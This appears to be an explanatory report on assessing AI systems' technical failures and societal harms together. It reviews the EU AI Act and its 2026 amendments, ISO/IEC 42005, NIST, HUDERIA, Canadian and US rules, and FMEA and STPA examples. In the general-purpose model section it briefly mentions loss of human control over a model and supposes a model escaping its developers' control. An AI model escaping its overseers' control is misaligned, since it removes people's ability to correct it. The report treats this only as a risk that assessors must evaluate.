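# Assessing the operational and societal risks of AI systems together

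## Operational failure and societal harm: the basic ideas

An AI system can harm people by failing, as when a diagnostic tool misses tumours, a benefits portal goes offline, or an attacker gets into a bank's lending model. It can also harm people while working as its makers intended, for instance by steering job adverts away from older workers. Engineers usually assess the failures, using tests and reliability methods. The second kind of harm usually goes to lawyers or policy staff, who assess it in a separate document and often at a different time. An integrated assessment examines both together, traces the links between them, and supports a single decision about the system.

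An operational failure occurs when a system does not do what its developers specified, through an error, an outage, a security breach or degraded accuracy. Societal harm is damage to groups, institutions or shared conditions, such as discrimination, lost access to services or weakened public trust, and it can occur whether or not the system failed. One incident can easily be both, because the first term describes what happens in a system and the second describes what happens to people.

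### From fault to harm

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose planning software calculates with too little numerical precision and produces NaN ("not a number") instead of a speed limit. The flaw in the code is a fault. A failure is the loss of a required function, or performance outside set limits, so the software fails when it can no longer hold the car to a speed limit. The car's condition is then a hazard, meaning that it can lead to harm. If the car hits someone, the injury is the harm.

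Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, likelihood depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. Khlaaf sorts severity into four categories and frequency into five bands, then uses a grid of the two to determine the risk. She does not cover how to estimate likelihood in her paper, and she calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

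Definitions of harm differ. ISO/IEC defines it as injury to health, or damage to property or the environment. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), from the UK's product safety office (OPSS), uses a broader definition that includes mental, social and economic effects, and can extend to the failure to deliver a benefit. The choice matters because an assessor using the narrower definition could study an automated welfare system, find no injuries or property damage, and report no harm, even though eligible families were not receiving their payments.

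In a 2009 introduction to the field, the International Association for Impact Assessment defined impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and what would happen without it. An impact can therefore be good or bad, and it always depends on a comparison. A classifier that misses some cancers has a good impact overall if doctors working alone used to miss more, though patients whose cancers it misses may still be harmed. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, explains that systems that support or replace human work need a human baseline for comparison, and that such baselines are hard to standardise.

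### Assessing, managing, auditing

People use "risk assessment" loosely for several activities. In the strict sense, an assessor identifies hazards, estimates the risks and judges whether they are tolerable. ISO/IEC defines tolerable as acceptable in a given context on "the current values of society", so even the most technical assessment includes a value judgement. In OPSS's approach, by contrast, assessors only estimate how large the risk is, and a separate step called risk evaluation considers public concern and policy.

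Risk management is the continuing work of finding and controlling an organisation's risks, and assessment is one part of it. Managers also have to deal with residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. An impact assessment is a structured study, normally before deployment, of how a system may affect people and society. In an audit, someone other than the team responsible examines a system, or an assessment of it, against stated criteria. An audit's value depends on those criteria, because auditors who check only that the paperwork is complete can pass a dangerous system.

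### Four routes to harm

The runaway car shows the shortest route, on which a failure hurts one person or the few people nearby.

A failure can also harm a whole group or an institution. Khlaaf gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier that is more likely to mistake cancer for something benign on non-white skin, because its training data do not properly represent some parts of the population. Each missed diagnosis may look ordinary on its own, but the pattern is discriminatory, and a hospital that relies on the tool gives some of its patients worse care.

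Other systems harm people while meeting their specification. For example, developers pay people to label toxic material so that a model can learn from it. Khlaaf describes a labeller who has to work through content promoting hate crimes against people of the labeller's own gender identity, which causes distress and possibly long-term mental illness. This harm occurs even when the pipeline works as intended, because the job is to read the material.

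Some harms come from small effects that add up across users or systems. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes the risk of "algorithmic monocultures". If very many people write with the help of the same few models, their writing can grow more alike even if each text is fine on its own. Such harms are hard to trace even in hindsight. The paper cites the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it.

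The routes are not entirely separate, because whether a harm counts as an operational failure depends on what the system's makers promised. The skin-cancer tool's misses are an operational failure if its makers promised a certain accuracy for every skin tone. If they promised only an average accuracy, the tool meets its specification, but its misses harm patients just as much.

### Why meeting the specification does not prove safety

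Khlaaf's central argument is that safety is different from meeting system requirements, which state what somebody wants a system to do. Many AI researchers, she writes, equate safety with a system meeting its intent or with its goals matching human values, but in engineering terms both are requirements. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others, which can come from the intended purpose itself as well as from a failed attempt to carry it out.

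She again uses the example of a self-driving car. A system requirement might be that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that when the car crosses a lane boundary, it must not force other road users to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement on every trip and still endanger road users behind it.

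A better specification would help, but developers can add safety requirements to it only once somebody has found them, and finding them takes a risk assessment. Khlaaf expects even well-meant specifications to leave hazards unexplored, given the complexity and scale of AI systems. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats* handles the problem by defining failure more broadly, so that a service has also failed if the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. The narrower definition has one advantage, which is that it separates whether the system did what its developers asked from whether they should have asked for it.

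Khlaaf argues from definitions and engineering practice, without experiments. One example of a system that meets its specification and harms people is enough to prove this particular claim, and the labellers' case is such an example.

### Two traditions

Safety engineering and impact assessment developed separately. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces safety engineering to the 1940s and to methods such as FMEA, which lists the ways each part can fail. Engineers used these methods in military technology and the Apollo programme, and treated an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors. Software made this view inadequate, because parts that each work can still interact badly. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, including people and organisations, which led to the hazard analysis method STPA.

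Safety engineers have mostly worked to prevent outcomes that everybody agrees are bad, such as plane crashes. Harms from AI, as Rismani and colleagues observe, are diverse, contested and dependent on context, so analysts have no agreed list of unacceptable outcomes. Teams that use ISO/IEC's definition of harm also tend to overlook lost benefits and damaged trust. Much analysis still examines one component at a time, such as a dataset or a model, and misses hazards that arise from several minor issues together.

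Impact assessment began with the environment. The US National Environmental Policy Act took effect on 1 January 1970, the European Union adopted a directive in 1985, and by 2009, according to IAIA, most countries required environmental assessments. Practitioners extended impact assessment to social, health and economic effects. Privacy regulators and human rights organisations later adopted it, and the EU AI Act includes a version for fundamental rights. ISO/IEC (2025) gives guidance on impact assessment for AI systems, including how to build it into an organisation's risk management.

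Impact assessors ask who gains, who loses and what would have happened otherwise, which a parts-failure analysis rarely covers. They tend to be weaker at explaining how a system fails. An assessment of a planned project starts from the plan, and an assessor without engineering help may never learn that the model degrades on scanned documents or that a server timeout turns into a rejected application. IAIA also notes that issuing a report only to comply with the law is seldom an effective way to do impact assessment.

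These are tendencies, and the border is already blurring. Khlaaf's own severity scale has discrimination and manipulation on it alongside injury and lost assets.

### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the whole-system view from safety engineering to the evaluation of generative AI. They proposed evaluating three levels: the AI system's capability, its interaction with people, and its effect on wider systems, such as the economy or public institutions.

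Evaluators can study misinformation at three levels at once. At the level of capability, they measure how likely the system is to produce false statements. At the level of human interaction, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who uses the system, in what setting, and whether the application clearly marks synthetic content. At the systemic level, they look at public knowledge and trust in shared media, which depend partly on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative sources exist. A result at one level suggests but does not establish what will happen at the next. For example, a fairly accurate model may mislead more people than one that produces many falsehoods, if people have stopped checking the accurate model's claims.

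Most evaluation effort has gone into capability. In a Google DeepMind survey (2023), 85.6% of evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The survey covered evaluations that its authors and reviewers knew of by October 2023, so the exact shares may be out of date, but later work describes the same imbalance. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) still treats this imbalance as an open problem and cites Microsoft and Google DeepMind as developers that acknowledge it. It adds that risk depends on the society as well as the model, since a country that patches its software quickly can absorb more cyberattacks. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) also describes many evaluations as purely or mainly technical. The imbalance matters more if capability scores are poor predictors of effects on people. *Open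 Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that they are, because models with comparable scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes across users and contexts.

### Who can see what

The provider of an AI system, meaning the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market, can inspect the training data, the model and the filters, so Weidinger and colleagues give developers the main responsibility for evaluating capability. But NIST notes that developers often do not know how customers will use the system. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, sees the actual users and decisions, but may not recognise that its use creates risks the developer never considered.

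Weidinger and colleagues think governments and other third parties are often best placed to evaluate systemic effects, because they have specialist knowledge, may have access to public data and can take a longer view. Independent auditors are also separate from the developer, but they often have poor access to the system. A content-moderation service can look like a single component to an outside auditor, while someone with internal access sees a model, output filters, queues for human review and layers of customisation.

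That comparison comes from *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026), which also includes a hypothetical example of a problem that arises across several parties. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, the company's server receives an intervention plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's moment of stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file, yet each organisation could examine its own component and find little wrong. Neumann and Singh write that typically no one can observe all the components and their interactions.

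### What makes an assessment integrated

An engineering report and an impact report can be combined only if, to begin with, they cover the same version of the system, the same uses, the same people and the same conditions. Khlaaf borrows a tool for setting this scope from work on self-driving cars. The tool, called the operational design domain, describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets. Likewise, if engineers tested the skin-cancer tool on one hospital's past patients and the lawyers wrote about national screening, nobody can combine their findings.

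The assessors also have to trace each serious failure forwards to the people it would hurt, and each harm back to the conditions behind it and to someone who can change them. Rismani and colleagues list these traceable chains between harms and the people who can mitigate them as one of the main benefits of analysing hazards across a whole system.

The work also has to lead to one decision about whether to release, change, restrict or stop the system. ISO/IEC warns that a measure against one risk can create another that is intolerable. For example, Weidinger and colleagues note that filters against toxic language can remove a disproportionate share of some groups' content. If engineers list such a filter as a safeguard and a rights team lists it as discrimination, both reports can be accurate, but someone still has to decide whether to use the filter.

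## What laws and standards require in one assessment

Few laws or standards require an integrated assessment by name, but several require large parts of one. They differ on who must do the assessment, which harms it must cover and whether it must end in a decision. Their texts are good evidence of what organisations must do, or are advised to do where a text is voluntary, but not of whether the resulting assessments find the right harms or prevent any.

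The EU AI Act has some of the most detailed binding rules. It splits the work between providers, who must manage risks under Article 9, and certain deployers, who must write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27. Both duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or public benefits, or because it is part of a product covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

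### The provider's risk management

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires a provider to run one continuous process for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, evaluates them along with the risks of foreseeable misuse, and adds what it learns from monitoring the system after release. To address these risks, it first changes the design where technically feasible, then controls the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

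A wrong output that injures a patient and a working model that discriminates therefore belong in the same process. Marion Ho-Dac, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), sees this as a new hybrid of product safety and human rights thinking. She argues that it expresses wider public interests in terms of fundamental rights. As a result, harms that can be described as damage to a person's rights, such as discrimination, are easier to bring under Article 9 than harms that are hard to describe that way, such as the slow convergence of everyone's writing style.

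Article 9 also comes close to requiring a single decision. The provider has to judge that the residual risk from each hazard is acceptable, and that the overall residual risk of the system is too. It also has to consider how its measures interact, since a fix for one problem can worsen another. But the article doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or give a method for weighing a small chance of injury against a larger chance of unfair refusal.

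Its testing rules suit some harms better than others. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. A threshold is natural for a rate of missed tumours and possible for a gap in error rates between ethnic groups, but much harder to set for a claimant's loss of dignity. A provider that relies on testing will therefore probably measure the failures and describe the other harms only briefly.

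### The deployer's rights assessment

Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It leaves out systems for critical infrastructure. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so
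- the people and groups whom the use is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if a risk materialises, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements

The deployer must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using the system and update the information when it changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment the provider has already made. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules for products on sale.

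Article 27 does not require deployers to judge the residual risk acceptable, as providers must. A deployer could describe a serious risk to disabled claimants, set up a complaints desk, notify the authority and then use the system. Other laws might prevent this, but Article 27 does not require the authority's approval before use. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

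### What passes between the two, and what gets lost

Suppose a provider sells a tool that helps a public office decide who is eligible for benefits, and the provider's tests show that the tool misreads scanned forms. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may create risks. The office must take this information into account in its FRIA. The office also knows, though the provider may not, that most people who post paper forms are elderly. If the provider reports the weakness and the office considers whom it affects, the FRIA will identify misread forms as a potential harm to elderly applicants.

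The rules do less to get information from the deployer back to the provider. Article 27 requires the office to send its FRIA results to the authority, but not to the provider. Once a high-risk system is running, deployers must monitor it and report relevant problems to the provider, who feeds the data back into the Article 9 process. The provider might therefore not learn about the elderly claimants until some of them have lost payments.

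Article 9 is also explicitly limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If the office closes its staffed counters and claimants can no longer get an error corrected, no change to the model will help much. The FRIA is where the office can identify this risk, provided it treats the closure of its counters as one of the system's risks.

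Many deployers do not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. For example, a private company that screens job applicants with AI is using a high-risk system, but it normally falls outside Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires the assessment. If the company's recruiters treat a rough score as a hard cut-off, the system's provider has to consider that misuse only as far as design or instructions can reasonably address it. A data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for risky uses of personal data, may cover part of this risk.

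Regulated products fall outside Article 27 too, because the article covers only systems classified as high-risk under Annex III. One example is the skin-cancer classifier that misses more cancers on non-white skin. If it is high-risk solely as a medical device, its provider has to consider discrimination under Article 9, but a public hospital that uses it does not have to carry out a FRIA, even though the hospital is the party that knows which patients it serves and how quickly a doctor would notice a missed case.

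The difference between the two duties may also vary by country. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article on public-sector deployers, argues that the Act's requirements for these assessments are a minimum that member states may exceed, while providers' duties are the same across the Union. If that reading is right, a country could close some of these gaps by requiring more of its public bodies, but could not require more of the providers whose information those bodies need.

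### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems and the FRIA requirement now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The original general date was 2 August 2026. Legislators attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

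A provider that lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without the new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. An unchanged system can still become more harmful if its users or surroundings change, so a rule tied to design will miss some cases that would worry an impact assessor.

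Several amendments affect how the two kinds of assessment can be combined. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must now tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing, unless the original provider clearly specified that the system should not be made high-risk. Deployers writing a FRIA have no equally specific right to information about failure modes and have to work from the instructions.

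The European Union also made it easier to look for discrimination. An assessor often cannot tell whether a system makes more errors for one ethnic group without knowing people's ethnicity, and privacy law tightly restricts the use of that data. Providers already had a narrow permission to use such data to find and correct bias. Deployers of high-risk systems now have one too, where the use is strictly necessary and strict safeguards are in place, but it does not require them to check for bias.

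For products, the amendments tie high-risk status more clearly to physical danger. An AI component used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This is sensible for a lawnmower's navigation aid, but it also means that a product feature that treats some users unfairly will not become high-risk by this route if its failure injures nobody.

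Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will go into an annex on health and safety, and it is not yet clear how much of Article 9's coverage of fundamental rights they will keep. The Commission may also limit how Article 9 applies to other products whose own laws protect people at least as well.

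In a smaller change, a deployer that has already written a data protection impact assessment may now copy relevant parts into its FRIA or cross-refer to them. This saves work and makes related findings easier to read together. But the data protection assessment starts from the processing of personal data, so a deployer that mostly copies could miss harms that have little to do with data, such as the closed counter.

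### The draft template and the missing standard

The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes it as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27. The EU's fundamental rights agency contributed to it. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must do a FRIA, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Office is recruiting deployers to try the template on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

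A questionnaire can help deployers who have never done an assessment before, and common questions make answers easier to compare. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether deployers have to explain how a known weakness in the system leads to a particular harm, or can answer questions about each separately. Deployers can already find advice in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which sets out a method for EU-funded researchers that is not official EU guidance. The method rates each right separately on four levels, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

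Providers do not yet have their equivalent, a harmonised standard on risk management. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the requested standards in October 2026. It covers quality management, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286.

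The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. Its writers finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The formal enquiry among national standards bodies began on 7 May 2026. Germany's public consultation, listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* gives a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the Annex III rules begin to apply.

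The draft builds on product safety. The provider works from hazards through "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations to harms, then controls the risks and evaluates each residual risk and the overall residual risk. A provider could use this sequence to trace a software fault to a violation of someone's rights. One annex gives examples of the whole chain, and another deals with fundamental rights, including how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them. Both annexes are "informative", the standards term for text that contains no requirements.

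CEN-CENELEC requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not give them acceptable levels. One standard could hardly fix a level for both a toy and a border-control system. Still, two careful providers could follow the same steps and accept quite different amounts of discrimination. It therefore matters who writes such a standard. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

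### ISO/IEC 42005, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance on AI impact assessment published in May 2025 (ISO, 2025), puts failures and societal harms closer together than the AI Act does. It is voluntary and meant for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Its two main parts cover how to run an assessment process (clause 5) and what to document (clause 6).

Clause 5 starts with documenting the process and integrating it with the organisation's other management processes, then covers timing, scope and responsibilities. The organisation next sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, along with scales for rating impacts, before it performs the assessment and analyses the results. The remaining subclauses cover reporting, approval, and monitoring and review. ISO recommends assessing at every stage from design to monitoring after release, so a single assessment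 before launch would not meet this recommendation.

Clause 6 begins with the scope of the assessment, then covers what the system does, its purpose, and its intended and unintended uses. It then covers the data, the algorithms and models, and the deployment environment, including geography and languages. After that, the assessor identifies the people the system directly affects and other interested parties. An assessor who follows this order has to understand the technology and its setting before writing about effects. Assessors who write from a project plan often lack that understanding.

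Subclause 6.8 covers effects, with benefits and harms in 6.8.2 and "AI system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse" in 6.8.3. Subclause 6.9 covers measures to address harms and benefits. A team that documents its work in this order will therefore have failures and societal harms side by side just before it decides what to do about them.

Benefits and harms take up about three pages of the guidance, while failures and misuse share a single page with the start of the next subclause. An engineer would need much more than that for a serious failure analysis. The guidance is useful for combining the results of such an analysis with a study of affected people, but much less useful as a replacement for the analysis.

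The connections are in its annexes. Annex A covers use with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for an organisation's whole AI management system, against which auditors can certify it. To be certified, an organisation must consider the results of AI impact assessments in its risk assessment, which is about as direct a link as any of these standards contains. A certificate shows that the management system meets the standard, but it doesn't show that any particular AI product is safe.

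Annex B deals with ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management. The two documents can differ in whose risks they cover. ISO/IEC 23894 follows a general approach that defines risk by an organisation's objectives, so a lawsuit over wrongly refused benefits counts as a risk to the office. An impact assessment focuses mainly on the family that went without money. An organisation that copies findings from one to the other without noticing this difference may rank harms by their effect on the organisation.

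The other three annexes contain a taxonomy of harms and benefits, advice on aligning the assessment with other assessments, and an example template. The advice on alignment is about four pages long, and an organisation that already writes privacy, security and human rights assessments will probably need it.

### Two voluntary frameworks

The US standards agency NIST takes a looser approach in its AI Risk Management Framework. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the framework's four functions. Organisations govern AI risks by assigning oversight and accountability, map the context and the people involved, measure likelihood and impact, and manage the risks through controls and monitoring.

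The NIST framework covers harm to people, including groups and society, as well as to organisations and ecosystems. Organisations following it evaluate reliability, security and safety alongside privacy and harmful bias. Under the manage function, they then determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. A company could build a thorough integrated assessment on this framework, but it could also complete only the easy parts, because NIST neither enforces the framework nor prescribes a method for tracing a failure to a social harm.

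HUDERIA, a method that a Council of Europe committee adopted in November 2024, covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Assessors first look for risk factors in the system's application, its design and development, and its deployment. They then involve the people the system may affect, assess the risks and impacts, and write a mitigation plan. They repeat the work as the system or its setting changes.

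HUDERIA's context analysis can identify technical risk factors in a system's design, such as poor training data, and its impact assessment can then consider which rights they threaten. For each impact, assessors consider its scale, how many people it reaches, whether it can be reversed and how likely it is. HUDERIA also covers democracy and the rule of law, so assessors can consider damage to institutions that an assessment of individual rights could miss. It is guidance and has no outside body to check the result. States that join the Council of Europe's AI treaty must adopt measures for managing such risks, but they can use methods other than HUDERIA.

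### Canadian and US government systems

Canada requires federal departments that automate decisions about people to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This online questionnaire covers the project, the system, the algorithm, the data, the kind of decision and its possible effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems. Some questions add to a risk score, and others give credit for mitigation. Irigoyen and colleagues count 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, while a later version has 65 and 41, according to the government.

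The tool expresses the risk score as a percentage of the maximum. It deducts 15% from that score only if a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. The result puts the system in one of four levels, divided at 25%, 50% and 75%. A system with a risk score of 55% would be at Level III without the deduction and Level II with it.

The level sets the department's duties. Level I requires little beyond basic documentation. From Level II up, the department must get peer review, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. In the example, a good mitigation score could therefore let the department automate a decision that a person would otherwise have to make.

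This is an advantage over frameworks whose findings have no consequences. Departments also have to publish their results. But the questionnaire adds up technical and social answers and has no question about how a technical problem could lead to a social one. An opaque algorithm and an irreversible decision each raise the score, yet officials can answer both questions correctly without working out whether the opacity would stop anyone from noticing a wrong decision in time to reverse it.

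US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It replaced M-24-10, which sorted AI uses into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". M-25-21 has a single category, "high-impact" AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency no longer has to choose between two categories for a benefits algorithm before working out what to assess.

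Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model's capability, and the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also includes a cost analysis, a plan for reassessment and the results of an independent review within the agency. An official must then accept the risk in writing. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal.

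On paper, this is closer to an integrated assessment than the AI Act's two documents. One file covers model quality, effects on people and a named person's decision, and the deployer is responsible for all of it. But the memorandum weakens the assessment by dropping M-24-10's separate duty to assess and mitigate algorithmic discrimination, so the depth of that analysis now depends more on the agency. It also lets agencies waive the requirements, although they must publish summaries of their waivers.

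### General-purpose models

A provider of a general-purpose model cannot know every use in advance, so assessing one deployment at a time does not work. For the most capable models, the AI Act requires providers to assess "systemic risks". These are large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through products built on the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can comply.

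Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society. For each risk, they develop scenarios of how it could arise, evaluate the model, and use criteria set beforehand to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

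The four risks include both system failures and harms from systems that work as intended. A model that escapes its developers' control has clearly failed, while one that writes an effective manipulative message may be doing exactly what its user asked. Assessors can use scenarios to trace the consequences of both. The four don't include discrimination or weakened public trust. The provider has to assess those only if its own search identifies them as systemic, which it is less likely to do if it looks mainly for catastrophes.

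The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The risk owners are executives, such as a head of research or product, who manage the risks from their models. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. The supervisory side of the board is responsible for oversight and gets assurance from someone such as the head of internal audit. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

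Giving every systemic risk an owner inside one company addresses a problem that the AI Act's split between providers and deployers leaves open. It does not help much with harms that appear only after a deployer has built the model into a product. According to the European Parliament briefing, following the Code also does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard.

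### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who assesses | Harms covered | Are failures and societal harms linked? | Who checks the result | Is it published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Same process, but no duty to trace one to the other | The provider itself for most Annex III systems; outside bodies for some biometric systems and products; authorities can inspect | No general duty |
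| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some credit and insurance deployers | Harm to affected people and groups, through their fundamental rights | Partly, through the provider's information | The authority receives the results; no approval required | Public authorities register a summary, with exceptions |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Harms and benefits to individuals and societies | Yes, in neighbouring subclauses | The organisation's own approval process | The organisation decides |
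| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | Yes in principle, without a set method | Internal experts or independent assessors; no enforcement | The organisation decides |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal department | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems | Combined in a score, but not traced | Peer reviewers from Level II; Treasury Board approval at Level IV | Yes |
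| HUDERIA | Public or private body that adopts it | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, through risk factors in design and deployment | No set outside checker | No general duty |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agency | Effects on rights and safety, including privacy and civil liberties | One file covers both | A reviewer within the agency; an official accepts the risk | Summaries of waivers, and an inventory of uses |
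| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Four set systemic risks, plus others the provider identifies | Yes, through risk scenarios | Internal assurance, outside evaluators in many cases, and the AI Office | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |

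## Tracing technical failures to social harms

Most of these laws and standards leave assessors to work out how a technical fault could harm people. Safety engineers have long had methods for this, and researchers have tried two of them, FMEA and STPA, on real and realistic AI systems. They found social harms as well as breakdowns with both methods, but did not check whether the predicted harms occurred.

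### How FMEA works

An analyst using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) begins by listing everything a system or process has to do. For each item, they record how it could go wrong, what the effect would be, what might cause it and which checks would catch it. A step can fail completely, work only partly, do too much, get worse over time or do something nobody intended, and each of these is a separate "failure mode".

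The analyst then gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10:

- severity: how bad the effect would be
- occurrence: how likely the cause is
- detection: how likely the failure is to escape the existing checks, with 10 for one that they would almost certainly miss

Multiplying the three scores gives the Risk Priority Number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The team deals with the highest numbers first, although multiplying ratings like these is mathematically dubious.

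Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, used FMEA on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Before training such a model, developers filter sensitive data out of the pictures and captions it will learn from. The team scored three ways in which this step could fail:

| What goes wrong | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk Priority Number |
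|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sensitive data stay in | Nobody required a filter | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Some of the sensitive data stay in | Wrong filter threshold | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| The filter also removes harmless data | Wrong filter threshold | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

The missing filter is the most severe failure but has the lowest number, because the developers check before training that someone has filtered the data. The analysis shows that this check would not catch a more likely failure, a filter that runs but misses things. The developers would have to notice that problem in the finished model's pictures, and by then the model might already be reproducing sensitive data.

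### How STPA works

An analyst using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts with the harm and works backwards to the decisions that could cause it, including decisions made while every component is working. In a supplement to *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues explain the method with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and whose predictions a judge may use in a criminal trial. The analysis goes as follows:

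1. Identify the losses, meaning outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. For COMPAS, these include loss of justice, loss of privacy and damage to the judge's credibility.
2. Choose the part of the system to study and identify its hazards. In the courtroom, one hazard is that the judge misuses the system.
3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. Instructions and other "control actions" run down the diagram, and feedback runs up. Each controller also has a picture of what it controls, which may be wrong.
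4. Find the unsafe control actions. The analyst considers what would happen if someone failed to take each action, took it wrongly, took it at the wrong time, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. For example, the judge might enter incorrect information.
5. Work out the loss scenarios, or why an unsafe action might happen. The judge may not know what data the program needs, and the program may return a score without any warning about the quality of the data.
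6. Write safety requirements that would prevent these scenarios. Here, the developer could make the program reject missing or implausible entries before it shows a score.

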